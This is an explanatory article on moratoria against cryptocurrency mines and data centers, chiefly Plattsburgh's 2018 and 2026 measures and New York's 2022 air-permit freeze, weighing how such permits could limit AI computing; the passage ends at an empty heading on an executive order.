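# Moratoria on cryptocurrency mining and data centers as precedents for halting AI computing

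## The permissions a large computing facility needs

A data center moratorium is a temporary official stop on approving or building large computing facilities, usually while a government writes rules for them. Since 2018, cities, states and national governments have imposed moratoria on cryptocurrency mines and on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run storage, online services and AI. They did so mostly out of concern for electricity supply, household bills, land and climate targets. Moratoria spread quickly across the United States in 2026. In August, the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count by the news outlet Heatmap of more than 530 local laws banning or restricting data centers. By then, New York's governor had paused new hyperscale data centers (very large ones, usually serving a single company) statewide. In early December,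 a stricter bill was heading to her for approval, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

These moratoria also bear on whether a state could halt the development of AI by halting the computing it runs on, a question most of the governments that imposed them never asked. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called its training compute. The chips that perform them need a building and a power supply, and both require someone's permission. An official who can refuse either permission has, in theory, some control over whether the model gets trained. How much control depends on which permission it is and what a developer can do without it.

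### Mines and data centers

A cryptocurrency mine earns coins by running computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, a method called proof of work. Computing faster earns more coins, so miners keep adding machines, which use a great deal of electricity. A data center is also a warehouse of computer racks with cooling and power equipment, but it sells storage, online services, or the training and running of AI models.

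Engineers and regulators measure mines and data centers in megawatts (MW), the rate at which a site can draw electricity. Floor area is a poor guide because some racks draw much more power than others. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for a nonprofit association of grid engineers, gives 10 to 15 kilowatts for a traditional rack of servers and 30 or more for a rack of AI chips. A 50 MW site running at full power for a year uses 438,000 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. Such a site draws more than four times as much power as the largest mine in Plattsburgh, a small city in upstate New York, which used about 11.5 MW according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh ends crypto-mining ban* (2019). It draws a tenth or less of the power of the 500 MW to 1.5 gigawatt sites that now account for much of the growth in American electricity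 demand.

A limit on a facility's megawatts only loosely limits its computation, because the share of electricity that reaches the computers varies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so 1.0 is the ideal. Meier and colleagues report an industry average of about 1.56, with Google at 1.09 and some miners at about 1.04. Out of 50 MW, about 32 MW reaches the computers at an average data center, compared with about 48 MW at one of those mines.

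Cryptocurrency mines and data centers differ most in how easily they move and how well they tolerate interruption. A mine can be delivered to a site in self-contained containers. Most mines have no batteries or backup generators, because those cost money and a mine that loses power forgoes only the coins it would have earned. Miners shut down by choice when electricity costs more than the coins are worth. Some sites can cut their power use by 95%, and a mine can typically be back to normal within 20 minutes. Cloud data centers, by contrast, have contracts that guarantee their customers uptime, and their operators pay for batteries to cover the first minutes of an outage and usually for generators to cover the rest.

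AI training falls somewhere in between. The chips work in step, so one failed machine stops the whole job, and this can happen tens of times a day. Operators therefore save the model's state at intervals and restart from the last save, so a training run tolerates a short outage better than a bank's servers do. But training is hard to move, because the chips need dense cooling, fast links to one another and a purpose-built hall that takes far longer to put up than a row of containers. Developers can, however, split one run across several data centers, even distant ones, which reduces any single location's control over the run.

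A site may also change from one kind to the other. In North Tonawanda, New York, a developer proposed turning a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data center. The city council extended its moratorium by a year in June 2026 while it studied the plan, as Kassahun (2026) reported in *North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns*.

### One 50 MW project, step by step

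The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), subtitled "No single agency approves a data center", is a fair guide to the approvals a company would need to build a 50 MW data center outside a mid-sized American town. Many of the reviews run at the same time.

The first permission is zoning, through which the town or county decides which uses to allow on which land. If its code already allows data centers on the chosen plot, staff check the plans against the code and approve them, generally without a hearing. The AI Now Institute notes in *Establish Conditional Use Permits* that many jurisdictions use this "by-right" approval, which leaves officials unable to attach conditions. If the plot needs rezoning, elected officials have to vote, and if they refuse, the company looks for another plot or town. A state can also take the decision away from the town. In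 Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority makes the land-use decisions inside its own project areas.

The company next needs a building permit and a fire review, which local officials also control. It cannot start construction without the permit, and nobody may occupy the finished building until inspectors give final approval. Withholding that approval is much more expensive than refusing at the zoning stage, because the company has already built the facility.

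The state's environmental agency handles air permits. A data center of this size needs backup generators, and in Utah these need a state approval order once they emit 5 tons a year of any of the main regulated pollutants. The public gets at least 30 days to comment, and air monitoring before construction can add about a year. If the agency refuses, the company loses its backup power and most customers who want guaranteed uptime. A refusal would barely affect a mine that buys its power from the grid, because it has no generators that need a permit. But a mine or data center that burns fuel on site for its main supply cannot run without one.

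Water is usually a smaller obstacle. Most projects buy from an existing water utility and need no water right of their own. Any site that disturbs an acre or more of ground generally needs a stormwater permit. A company that wants its own wells must apply to the state, and neighbors then have 20 days to protest. A company that is refused water generally has to redesign its project, often to use cooling that needs less water and more electricity.

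A computing facility also needs land. An American developer normally buys or leases it from a private owner, and no official has to approve the transaction. Where the state owns most of the land, as in Singapore, the government can decline to lease it.

The grid connection is the contract and equipment that let the site draw power from the public network. The utility studies whether its lines and transformers can carry another 50 MW. In Maryland, it does this with PJM, the regional grid operator, according to the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). A long delay can stop a project almost as effectively as a refusal. *Large Loads Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, notes that some developers want power within one or two years, while a new transmission project can take a decade. Developers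 respond by filing speculative requests to find the fastest connection, so a refusal in one place may only move the project to another site they had already lined up. A company with no grid connection can still generate its own power on site, "behind the meter", but it then needs a larger air permit from the environmental agency.

The last requirement is a tariff, which sets the price and terms of the power supply and often needs approval from a state utility commission. A tariff does not forbid a project, but it can end one whose profit margin depends on cheap power, which is much more true of a mine than of an AI company. In Plattsburgh, mining helped push residential bills up by more than 6% in January 2018, and the state commission then approved a rule that made miners alone pay for the extra power the city had to buy because of them.

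The company needs nearly all of these approvals, so any one refusal can stop the project as designed. The computing may still go ahead, because the company may find other land nearby if a landlord refuses, and a site without engines has little need for an air permit. The grid connection is the hardest to replace, because 50 MW of private generation is expensive and needs its own permits.

### New sites, expansions and running machines

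A government can refuse new facilities, freeze the expansion of existing ones, or order running machines off. Laws called moratoria differ considerably in which of these they do. Plattsburgh's proposed law of 2026, set out in the City of Plattsburgh's *Public Hearing* (2026), is unusually explicit. For twelve months, no city body could issue a building permit, zoning permit, site plan approval or certificate of occupancy for a new "High Energy Use Facility", for the expansion of one, or for the conversion of an existing building into one. The threshold is only 300 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the imaginary project's demand. Facilities already running lawfully could continue to operate. Bradley (2026) reported in *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”* that the council had scheduled a vote for October 15, 2026.

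A freeze on expansion must specify whether expansion is measured by electricity use or computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An operator who replaces old machines with new ones can compute more without using more electricity. The Plattsburgh proposal allows replacement equipment only if it does not materially increase either electrical demand or processing capacity. New York State's 2022 mining law did not limit processing capacity. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*, barred the renewal of a power plant's air permit only where mining's electricity use would rise. A mine powered by such a plant could have legally switched to faster machines, provided its electricity use did not grow.

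Switching off running machines is technically the easiest of these measures, at least for cryptocurrency mines and AI training, which can both restart without much loss. It is the hardest legally and politically, because the government has to withdraw a permission instead of declining to give one. Permits that expire are a compromise, because the government can refuse to renew them for a facility that is already operating. New York had that option in 2022 but used it only to limit growth. None of the five main cases below involved a general order to shut down running machines, though China gave such orders to its cryptocurrency miners in 2021.

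### Grandfathering

Grandfathering means exempting facilities or applications that existed before a rule took effect. In Plattsburgh it covered two mines, which kept operating through the 2018 moratorium but could not expand, according to WAMC's *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium*. Elsewhere the exemption extended to projects not yet built. New York's mining law applied only to applications filed after November 22, 2022, the day it came into force, according to the annotation to *N.Y. Envtl. Conserv. Law § 19-0331* (2022). In August 2026 the town of Orangetown, north of New York City, passed a moratorium that exempted a second data center from the company DataBank, which was already before the planning board. Residents were unhappy with the exemption, Guerra (2026) reported in *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*.

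Which projects a moratorium exempts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a county has 200 MW of computing in operation, 150 MW approved but unbuilt, and 100 MW in pending applications. If its moratorium exempts all of these, computing there can still grow to 450 MW during the moratorium. If it exempts only operating sites, the total stays at 200 MW. A long public debate before the vote widens this gap by giving developers time to file applications. Because a large site takes years to plan and build, even a strict stop on new applications may affect only the list of waiting projects in its first year or two.

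### The five main cases

Each of the five main cases involved a different permission. Plattsburgh's council acted first, in March 2018, to protect natural resources, residents' health and the city's "character and direction", according to the law quoted in *Bitcoin Mining Was Just Banned in a Small Town* (Davies, 2018). The council could end the moratorium early once it judged the law's purposes fulfilled, according to the City of Plattsburgh's *Common Council Meeting Minutes 02/21/2019* (2019), and it did so soon after that meeting. New York State's reason was climate policy. Fortune's *New York bans new crypto mining power plants—for now* (2022) reports that environmentalists objected to miners running their own gas-burning plants, while the industry complained that the law singled it out. The law lapsed after two years, and a bill introduced afterward to extend it died in July 2025, according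 to Plural Policy's *A 5353* (2025). In Dublin, the criteria for grid connections created a de facto moratorium, though no official act called it one.

| Place | Start | Permission withheld | Coverage and size threshold | Stated reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plattsburgh, New York | March 2018 | City land-use approval | New or expanded commercial mines | Power bills, safety, city character | Early 2019; council vote, 5–1, after a new tariff and local rules |
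| New York State | November 2022 | State air permits | Fossil-fuel plants powering mines behind the meter; no MW threshold | Climate targets | November 2024; expired |
| Singapore | 2019 | State land and power capacity | New data centers | Electricity use, climate targets | 2022; competitive allocation of limited capacity |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 | Building permits | New data centers | Land and grid capacity | 2020; new planning rules |
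| Dublin | 2021 | Grid connections | New data centers, judged by criteria | Security of electricity supply | 2025; new national connection policy |

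## City land-use moratoria: Plattsburgh in 2018 and the local stops of 2026

In March 2018 Plattsburgh became the first American city to stop new cryptocurrency mines. Its residents were angry about their electricity bills, but the council had no authority to set electricity prices or refuse a customer access to the grid. Instead, it used its control over land use to delay new mines while the state changed the price of their electricity.

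### How mining raised household bills

Plattsburgh receives a fixed quota of cheap hydropower under an agreement from the 1950s, when the Moses-Saunders dam was built on the St. Lawrence River. The quota was 104 MW in 2018, normally more than enough for a city of about 20,000 people. The city's nonprofit utility, the Municipal Lighting Department, resells the power at close to cost. Households paid about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial users about 2 cents, according to Vice's *The City That Banned Bitcoin Mining*, while the American average was a little over 10 cents. When demand rose above the quota, the utility had to buy the excess on the open market, and it passed the cost on to all its customers in proportion to their electricity use.

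Two companies were mining commercially in the city. Coinmint, based in Puerto Rico, drew about 11 MW, much of it in a shopping center behind a discount store. Zafra, which local teenager Ryan Brienza had founded in high school, drew about 0.2 MW in an old paper mill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plattsburgh Puts Its Foot Down On Commercial Cryptomining Operations*. The winter was very cold, many residents heated with electricity, and the city went over its quota twice. The state regulator, the New York Public Service Commission, calculated in its *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018) that the two miners had raised the city's energy costs by more than $200,000 in January alone. This produced the rise of over 6% in household bills mentioned earlier.

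A rough calculation gives one household's share of the $200,000. If the city drew exactly 104 MW through all 744 hours of January, it used about 77 million kilowatt-hours, and the $200,000 added about 0.26 cents to each. A home with electric heating might use 3,500 kilowatt-hours in such a month and owe about $158 at the normal rate. The adjustment would add about $9, or just under 6%. That is close to the commission's figure and to the "nearly $10" that Benetton, Compiani and Morse quote in *When cryptomining comes to town* (2023) from the Congressional Research Service.

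The miners used about a tenth of the city's electricity, so under this rule they paid about a tenth of the extra cost they had caused, or about $21,000. Everyone else paid the remaining $179,000. If the miners had covered all of it, they would have paid about 2.4 cents more per kilowatt-hour, instead of a quarter of a cent more.

Residents complained of much larger increases. Mayor Colin Read had heard of bills rising by $100 or $200, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bitcoin mining banned by New York town upset over soaring electricity bills* mentioned increases of up to $300. Mold-Rite Plastics, which employed nearly 500 people in the city, said its bill had gone up by $22,000 in a month. The calculation above gives an increase of less than $6,000 for a 2.9 MW factory like this one. The commission had counted only the cost that the miners caused in January. The bills also reflected extra heating,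 and probably some expensive power that the city would have bought in such a cold winter even without the miners. Mining did raise bills, but it seems to have accounted for only a small part of the worst ones.

### The moratorium of March 2018

City and state utility policies prevented Plattsburgh from refusing to connect businesses, limiting how much power they used or charging particular customers more. A new miner needed only a building zoned for industry, a building permit and wiring that could carry the load.

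More miners planned to come, and Read told Vice that some of the proposals were for 20 or 30 MW each. He said mines could take 100 MW within two months if the city admitted them all. The city would have gained little in return. The miners leased their buildings, so their success did not raise property values, and the city had no income tax to collect from their investors. Coinmint employed two or three people full time at its shopping-center site, according to one of its workers there, and Read said the restaurant across the street employed more people than the Bitcoin mines.

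He proposed the moratorium at the beginning of March. The council passed it unanimously on March 15, after a hearing so crowded that some residents watched a video feed from the foyer. Pelkey (2018), in *This Upstate City Just Banned Bitcoin Mining*, identifies it as Local Law P-3 of 2018. The city would not consider applications for new commercial cryptocurrency mines for up to 18 months, and violators faced fines of up to $1,000 a day. The law exempted Coinmint and Zafra as long as they did not expand. Its stated purpose was to give the city time to write land-use and utility rules that would protect its "natural, historic, cultural and electrical resources". The word "electrical", unusual in a land-use law, tied the moratorium directly to the power quota. The law did not cover other kinds of data center.

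Opinions at the hearing did not divide neatly between residents and miners, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining* (2018). Some residents wanted relief from their bills. Ernie Gillespie, who lived across the street from a mine, complained about its noisy cooling fans and said the city had zoned the area for industry without considering the seven homes there. Steven Crane, a computer scientist at the local state university, thought the existing mines were run responsibly but worried about future operators.

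Cristian Balan, who taught at the same university, objected that 18 months was "a lifetime on the internet" and that every technology company would take the law to mean it was unwelcome. The manager of an industrial park said he had other cryptocurrency companies waiting to move in and was already looking for power from outside the city's supply. Coinmint offered to shut down for a few days whenever the city approached its quota. Brienza's business partner, Tom Pillsworth, told Vice that miners were "more than willing to pay" for the excess themselves.

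The miners' two offers would have dealt with the bills without keeping anyone out. Coinmint's offer was technically realistic because a mine loses little by stopping. But the city could not change its rates without the state commission's approval, and a voluntary shutdown by Coinmint would have done nothing about the next 30 MW applicant. The moratorium let the council keep the problem from growing in the meantime.

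### Rider A and the early end

On February 15, two weeks before Read proposed the moratorium, an association of 36 municipal utilities had asked the state's Public Service Commission for a new electricity tariff called Rider A. The commission approved it on March 15, the same day as the council's vote, and it took effect on March 23. The commission used an emergency procedure because, it said, waiting for the normal comment period would leave other customers paying the miners' costs.

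Rider A is the rule mentioned earlier that made miners alone pay for the extra power bought on their account. It applied to "high density load" customers, who had to meet three conditions:

- a maximum demand above 300 kilowatts;
- annual use above 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot;
- no place in the state program that gives cheap hydropower to employers, for which existing customers needed at least 50 jobs per megawatt.

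The tariff identified miners by how they used electricity and how few people they employed, without mentioning cryptocurrency. Its density threshold of 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot was high. Among the association's customers without a hydropower allocation, a packaging company used the most electricity per square foot, at about 150 kilowatt-hours. A mine running at 11 MW all year would need a building of more than 385,000 square feet to fall below the threshold.

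The commission also wanted to protect the utilities from customers who might leave. A miner had to pay in advance for any new equipment its connection required, and the utility repaid the money over at most ten years from the revenue the miner brought in. The miner also had to provide a deposit or letter of credit worth two months' bills. Smaller places faced even greater risks than Plattsburgh. The association estimated that a single 5 MW customer would raise the average household's bill in the village of Akron by about 30%.

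Eight days after the council's vote, the state had dealt with the main complaint behind it. The moratorium stayed in force for another eleven months because the city had other concerns. Read said officials did not fully understand the fire, building-code and safety risks of filling old commercial buildings with hot machines. In October 2018 the council passed a local law on these matters. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Plattsburgh, New York Common Councillors Propose Strict Safety Rules* (2018), the proposal required sensitive smoke detectors connected to a gas-based fire suppression system and covered heat, nuisance and special use permits. Bitcoinist reported that the adopted law limited noise to 90 decibels at 25 feet from the building. That is about as loud as a gasoline lawn mower, and some councilors asked where the number had come from. Read wanted to pass the law first and deal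 with noise separately.

Councilor Patrick McFarlin moved to lift the moratorium in December 2018, arguing that the October law had achieved its purpose, but the council postponed the motion while it revised its noise rules. The council voted to lift the moratorium in late February 2019. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise and WAMC both gave the result as 5–1 in their full reports, though a shorter WAMC item, *Plattsburgh Lifts Cryptocurrency Moratorium*, gives 6–1. The moratorium had lasted a little over eleven months. Later accounts that give its length as 18 months mistake the maximum for the actual duration.

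Peter Ensel, who voted against lifting the moratorium, argued that even if miners paid the full price of their power, they might use so much that the city would have none left for a manufacturer with more jobs to offer. Rider A did not address this problem. Brienza was pleased that he could finally expand, but he did not expect many newcomers, because the price of Bitcoin had fallen and much of the interest in mining had gone with it. The price drop also makes the moratorium's effect hard to judge. The moratorium kept Zafra from growing and may have kept out the applicants who wanted 20 or 30 MW, though many of them might have given up anyway. It did not reduce the mining already there. Coinmint drew about 11 MW when the moratorium began, and the city's largest mine drew about 11.5 MW when it ended.

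Coinmint objected more to the Rider A tariff than to the moratorium. It spent nearly a year in a legal fight with the city's utility over the roughly $1 million deposit that Rider A required, according to Electricity Forum's *Cryptocurrency firm in Plattsburgh fights $1 million electric charge*. That makes sense for a company already operating in the city, because Rider A imposed a cost on its existing machines, while the moratorium limited its growth but also kept competitors away from the cheap power.

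### What mining cost upstate New York

Benetton and colleagues tried to measure mining's effect on electricity bills across upstate New York, the state outside New York City and Long Island. Most of the region has no quota like Plattsburgh's. The grid operator bases the wholesale price in each place on the cost of the last power plant it has to call on, adjusted for distance and congestion on the lines. A mine that forces it to call on a more expensive plant raises the price for other customers.

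Benetton and colleagues used the price of Bitcoin as an instrumental variable to estimate how much of the electricity price is due to miners. Comparing electricity prices with electricity use would not show this, because each affects the other. When Bitcoin rises, mining becomes more profitable and miners use more electricity, but households have no reason to change how they heat their homes. The part of the electricity price that moves with Bitcoin can therefore be attributed to mining.

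The study used monthly data for each town and utility to estimate how much electricity prices rose and fell with the price of Bitcoin, and how households and small businesses responded. A 10% increase in the price of electricity reduced household use by only about 0.7% and small-business use by only about 1.7%. The study then compared customers' actual bills with their estimated bills without mining.

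| Estimated effect of mining, upstate New York | Per year |
|---|---|
| Extra cost to all households | $204 million |
| Extra cost to all small businesses | $92 million |
| Extra cost to the average household | $88 |
| Extra cost to the average small business | $168 |
| Extra local government revenue | almost $40 million |
| Net loss to local customers | $257 million |

The extra revenue offset only about 14% of the loss. Power producers also gained perhaps $62 million, assuming a 15% margin on their additional sales, but those profits did not necessarily stay in the region.

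These are large sums for an industry that the researchers could find in only 15 communities. The estimate depends on nothing else having raised electricity prices when Bitcoin was expensive. Bitcoin peaked in the winter of 2017–18, the same cold winter in which Plattsburgh exceeded its quota. Benetton and colleagues got nearly the same totals after adjusting for weather, the most obvious alternative explanation, but a coincidental rise in fuel prices could still have inflated the result. Their main data come from the large investor-owned utilities, so the $88 is not an estimate for Plattsburgh, which runs its own utility. The evidence that mining raised other people's bills is good, but the exact total is much less certain.

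They doubted that local bans would help. A ban would probably move the mines to another town, and the town that passed it would lose the tax revenue. On a shared grid, its residents might still pay higher prices, because a mine elsewhere in the region can raise them. They preferred quotas or special electricity prices, of which Rider A is an example.

Their work on China is relevant to Ensel's objection. Chinese provinces fix electricity prices, so a shortage leads to rationing instead of higher bills. In the inland cities where mines had opened, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% a year and wages by 10%, compared with what the researchers would otherwise have expected. This suggests that mines can crowd out other employers when power is scarce and its price cannot rise. Plattsburgh's position was milder because it could always buy more power at a higher price.

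### Plattsburgh tries again

By 2026 the city's concern had shifted from the price of electricity to the amount available. In May, Mayor Hughes introduced a permanent permit system for any computing facility using 1 MW or more. The findings in the City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-1 of 2026* (2026) make almost the same point as Ensel, that such facilities could leave less municipal power for other businesses and for homes. Operators would need the council's approval and a bond of at least $1 million to guarantee their utility bills. The city could count related sites as one, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting its machines among several buildings.

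The proposal also set a minimum number of on-site employees: 12 for a facility using between 1 and 2 MW, and 18 for one using 2 MW or more. Because the requirement stops rising at 18, it is strictest for small operators relative to their electricity use. A 2 MW site would need nine jobs per megawatt, while a mine as large as Coinmint's could comply with fewer than two per megawatt. The findings suggest the aim was to make large users provide jobs in proportion to their electricity use, but the rule would not do that.

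In August Hughes introduced the twelve-month moratorium described earlier, this time to give the city time to finish a general revision of its zoning. The 2018 law applied only to cryptocurrency mining, but the new proposal also covers AI computing, cloud computing and machine learning, if a facility exists mainly for any of this work. A factory that drew as much power would be exempt. The 300-kilowatt threshold matches Rider A's, and the proposal also covers any computing site that needs high density service under the city code.

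That threshold would stop almost any commercial AI facility. If a rack of AI chips draws 30 kilowatts, 300 kilowatts can power ten racks, not counting cooling. The proposal would also prevent a closed facility from reopening if it needed a new city approval. An owner could ask for an exemption, but would have to show at a public hearing that the moratorium caused an extraordinary hardship unique to the property.

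The plan described earlier to convert a cryptocurrency mine for AI gave North Tonawanda, at the other end of the state, a more immediate reason to act. The mine had drawn noise complaints for years, and residents urged the city to write stricter rules before it allowed anything new on the site. The council voted unanimously to extend its moratorium, which put the conversion on hold, according to The Energy Mag's *North Tonawanda Extends Data Center Pause as AI Conversion Plan Faces Pushback* (2026). A land-use moratorium can easily block a conversion because the building and its power supply already exist, so the city's approval may be one of the few things the developer still lacks.

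### The spread of local moratoria

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centers. Most of the measures were temporary and gave officials time to write development standards. Aton argued that local restrictions are harder for large technology companies to deal with than state ones, because the companies have to lobby hundreds of governments and follow different rules in each place.

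The pauses varied in length. Cleveland's covered only standalone data centers and was for three months, with a possible three-month extension, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). East Fishkill, a town in New York's Hudson Valley, chose three years. Milwaukee's council voted unanimously for a moratorium in October, according to Jannene's *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

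The count of more than 530 local restrictions is therefore a poor measure of how much computing they prevented. Some towns acted after the project that worried them was gone. In Lansing, Michigan, the AI company Deep Green withdrew its plan for a downtown data center in April, and the council passed a 182-day moratorium by 7–1 in July, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). In East Fishkill, a developer had proposed a data center more than ten times the size of the state's largest. By the time the town passed its moratorium in June, the project had disappeared from the grid operator's list of connection requests, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026). Neither moratorium stopped the original project, though each would block similar proposals from other companies while it lasted.

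Opponents of these measures mostly talked about jobs and investment. Some Lansing residents expected developers to go to other cities, and Jason Brown, a representative of a plumbers' and pipefitters' union local, warned that the pause could hurt the city's economy. Opponents won in some places. In Clinton, Iowa, almost all of the 52 people who spoke at a June council meeting asked for a moratorium, but the council voted 5–2 against passing one on its first reading, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Majority of Clinton City Council vote down data center moratorium*.

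In September the town board of Massena, New York, voted 3–2 to clear the way for a 635 MW data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). That is six times Plattsburgh's entire hydropower quota in 2018. Massena is about two hours' drive from Plattsburgh, and Coinmint had been planning a much larger mine there before the 2018 moratorium began, so companies looking for power in northern New York have not depended on the consent of any one city.

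Other local governments wanted permanent bans. Holyoke, Massachusetts, considered a two-year moratorium in June but adopted a ban, according to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026). The council president, Tessa Murphy-Romboletti, voted against it because she thought a moratorium would be legally safer. The city's lawyers had pointed out that the state attorney general approved another town's moratorium because it was limited in scope and duration. The town of Lansing, New York, was also moving toward a zoning ban in November. The ban would block a project by TeraWulf, a cryptocurrency miner that has moved into AI data centers. The company had already gone to court over the town's handling of public records, according to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026).

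### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or only expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed a project. The result shows strong opposition in the places that voted, but it is weaker evidence about the country as a whole because a local measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute.

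The measure in Trenton, Ohio, was binding. About 80% of voters approved a city charter amendment that prohibits data centers with a demand above 25 MW. Changing a city charter in Ohio takes another popular vote, whereas a council can repeal its own moratorium by a simple vote, as Plattsburgh's did. The limit is half the demand of the 50 MW project used as an example earlier, and a tenth of that of the 250 MW data center that the developer Prologis was already building in Trenton.

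Prologis had a zoning certificate from December 2025 and said it had spent more than $42 million on the project. It sued the city nine days after the election, arguing that the amendment could not undo approvals the company already held. On the same day, the planning commission of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, voted 5–0 to approve another contested data center. Bethlehem had adopted stricter zoning rules in October, but the developers had applied before then, and the commission judged their plans under the old rules.

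## State permit freezes: New York's 2022 mining law and 2026 data-center order

A city can block a project only within its own limits, but a state can block some projects anywhere within its borders because they need its environmental permits. New York has frozen such permits twice. In November 2022 it stopped issuing air permits to certain power plants that supplied cryptocurrency mines, and in July 2026 it stopped processing most of its environmental permits for large data centers. Each time, the state committed to studying the whole industry during the freeze. The first freeze expired before officials had finished their study. The second has no fixed end date and lasts until its study is finished.

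### Which power plants the 2022 law covered

The 2022 law was a response to a new use for old power plants. A gas plant that sells only to the grid may run for just part of the year, when electricity is expensive. If its owner installs a cryptocurrency mine next door, the plant has a customer around the clock. Greenidge Generation did this at a plant on Seneca Lake, in upstate New York, that had switched from coal to natural gas. A typical gas plant emits a little under half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so powering a 50 MW mine all year adds about 200,000 tons.

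The bill that became law was A7389-C (New York State Assembly, 2021). For two years, it barred the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing new air permits for plants that burned a carbon-based fuel and supplied a proof-of-work mine behind the meter. The ban applied even if the mine used only part of a plant's output, so an owner could not avoid it by selling most of the power to the grid.

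| Applicant during the two-year freeze | Effect of the law |
|---|---|
| New fossil-fuel plant supplying a mine behind the meter | No air permit |
| Existing plant of this kind, renewing its permit in order to supply more power for mining | No renewal |
| Existing plant of this kind, renewing without supplying more power for mining | Renewal still possible |
| Plant whose owner applied on or before November 22, 2022 | Old rules |
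| Mine that buys its power from the grid | None |
| Mine with its own hydro, wind or solar power | None |

The law's largest gap was its exemption for grid-powered mines of any size. It did not affect either of Plattsburgh's mines, because both bought their electricity from the city. A grid-powered mine can still cause emissions, since a gas plant elsewhere may have to burn more fuel to supply it, but the mine needs no air permit of its own, so the state had no permit to withhold. A smaller gap was that major air permits last up to five years, so an owner who had recently renewed one might not have to apply again until the freeze was over.

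The law also did not shut down the two plants that were most responsible for its passage. Greenidge had applied to renew its permit well before the law took effect, and the state had already refused. The plant kept operating while the company challenged the refusal, because New York lets a business that applied for renewal on time continue under its old permit until a final ruling. The gas plant in North Tonawanda, which powered the mine that a developer now wants to convert for AI, also predated the law. Even if both owners had applied later, the state could still have renewed their permits if their mines used no more electricity than before.

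### The climate argument and the governor's delay

Lawmakers justified the freeze by the state's climate law, which requires New York to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 85% and reach net zero emissions across the economy by 2050. According to the bill's findings, the continued expansion of mining would "greatly increase the amount of energy usage" in the state and affect its compliance with those targets. Unlike Plattsburgh's law, the findings do not mention household bills.

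The mining industry objected that the state was singling out one use of electricity. It had a point, since a gas plant emits the same carbon dioxide whoever buys the power, and the law would have allowed an identical plant to supply a factory or an ordinary data center. The best reply is that mining, unusually, gave owners a reason to restart old plants or run them far more often. That reply is weaker now than in 2022 because AI companies also want power from on-site gas plants.

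Miners also warned that the law would eliminate jobs in upstate New York. Plattsburgh's experience weakens this argument, because mines there employed very few people for the power they used. The argument is somewhat stronger for a mine attached to a power plant, because the plant's own workers might lose their jobs if the plant closed.

It is also unclear how much the law added to powers the state already had. On June 30, 2022, almost five months before the freeze began, the environmental department refused to renew Greenidge's air permit because mining at the plant was inconsistent with New York's climate goals, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Denies Air Pollution Permit*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigned against the plant, called the decision precedent-setting. But a refusal of that kind depends on the evidence about one plant, and the owner can dispute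 it. The 2022 law made refusal automatic for new plants, so the owner could dispute only whether the law's definition applied.

The legislature passed the bill in early June 2022, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on November 22, two weeks after she won that year's election. Because the law covered only applications filed after it took effect, anyone planning a gas-powered mine had more than five months to apply under the old rules, knowing that a freeze was likely.

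### A study that arrived after the freeze

The law also ordered the environmental department to write a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), which studies the effects of a whole class of projects instead of a single one. It had to cover at least ten subjects, including the number and location of the state's mines, how much electricity each used and from what source, the resulting emissions, the effects on water and public health, and the industry's social and economic costs and benefits.

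The department had one year to finish, until November 22, 2023. That schedule was never very realistic. The law required 120 days of public comment on the draft and at least one hearing in each of eight regions, which left about eight months to decide what to study, collect data from private companies, write the draft and answer the comments.

The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation had already missed the deadline for the final study when it asked the public to comment, by February 9, 2024, on the draft scope, the document that lists the questions a study will answer. It released the final scope on April 10 (New York State Department of Environmental Conservation, 2024). In October, Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that there was still no study. The freeze expired on November 22, 2024, and the state could again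 issue the permits it had withheld.

The department published its draft in May 2025, about six months after the freeze ended. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), a law firm's guide to the draft, describes it as an account of mining's environmental, social and economic harms and benefits, and of ways the state could reduce the harms. Because the freeze had lapsed, these proposals could only have influenced a new law, and the bill to extend the moratorium died that July, while the public was still commenting on the draft.

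The comment period closed in September 2025. Earthjustice and 27 environmental organizations then urged the department to finalize the study quickly and to work with lawmakers on mining's effect on energy costs (Reinvent Albany, 2025). Three years after the legal deadline, the department does not appear to have published a final version.

The environmental groups had wanted the state to work out permanent rules during the freeze. The law only delayed permits for a small group of power plants by two years, and most of those plants may never have applied anyway. The department faced no consequences for missing the deadline, because the law provided no penalty and did not extend the freeze until the study was ready.

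### Executive Order 62

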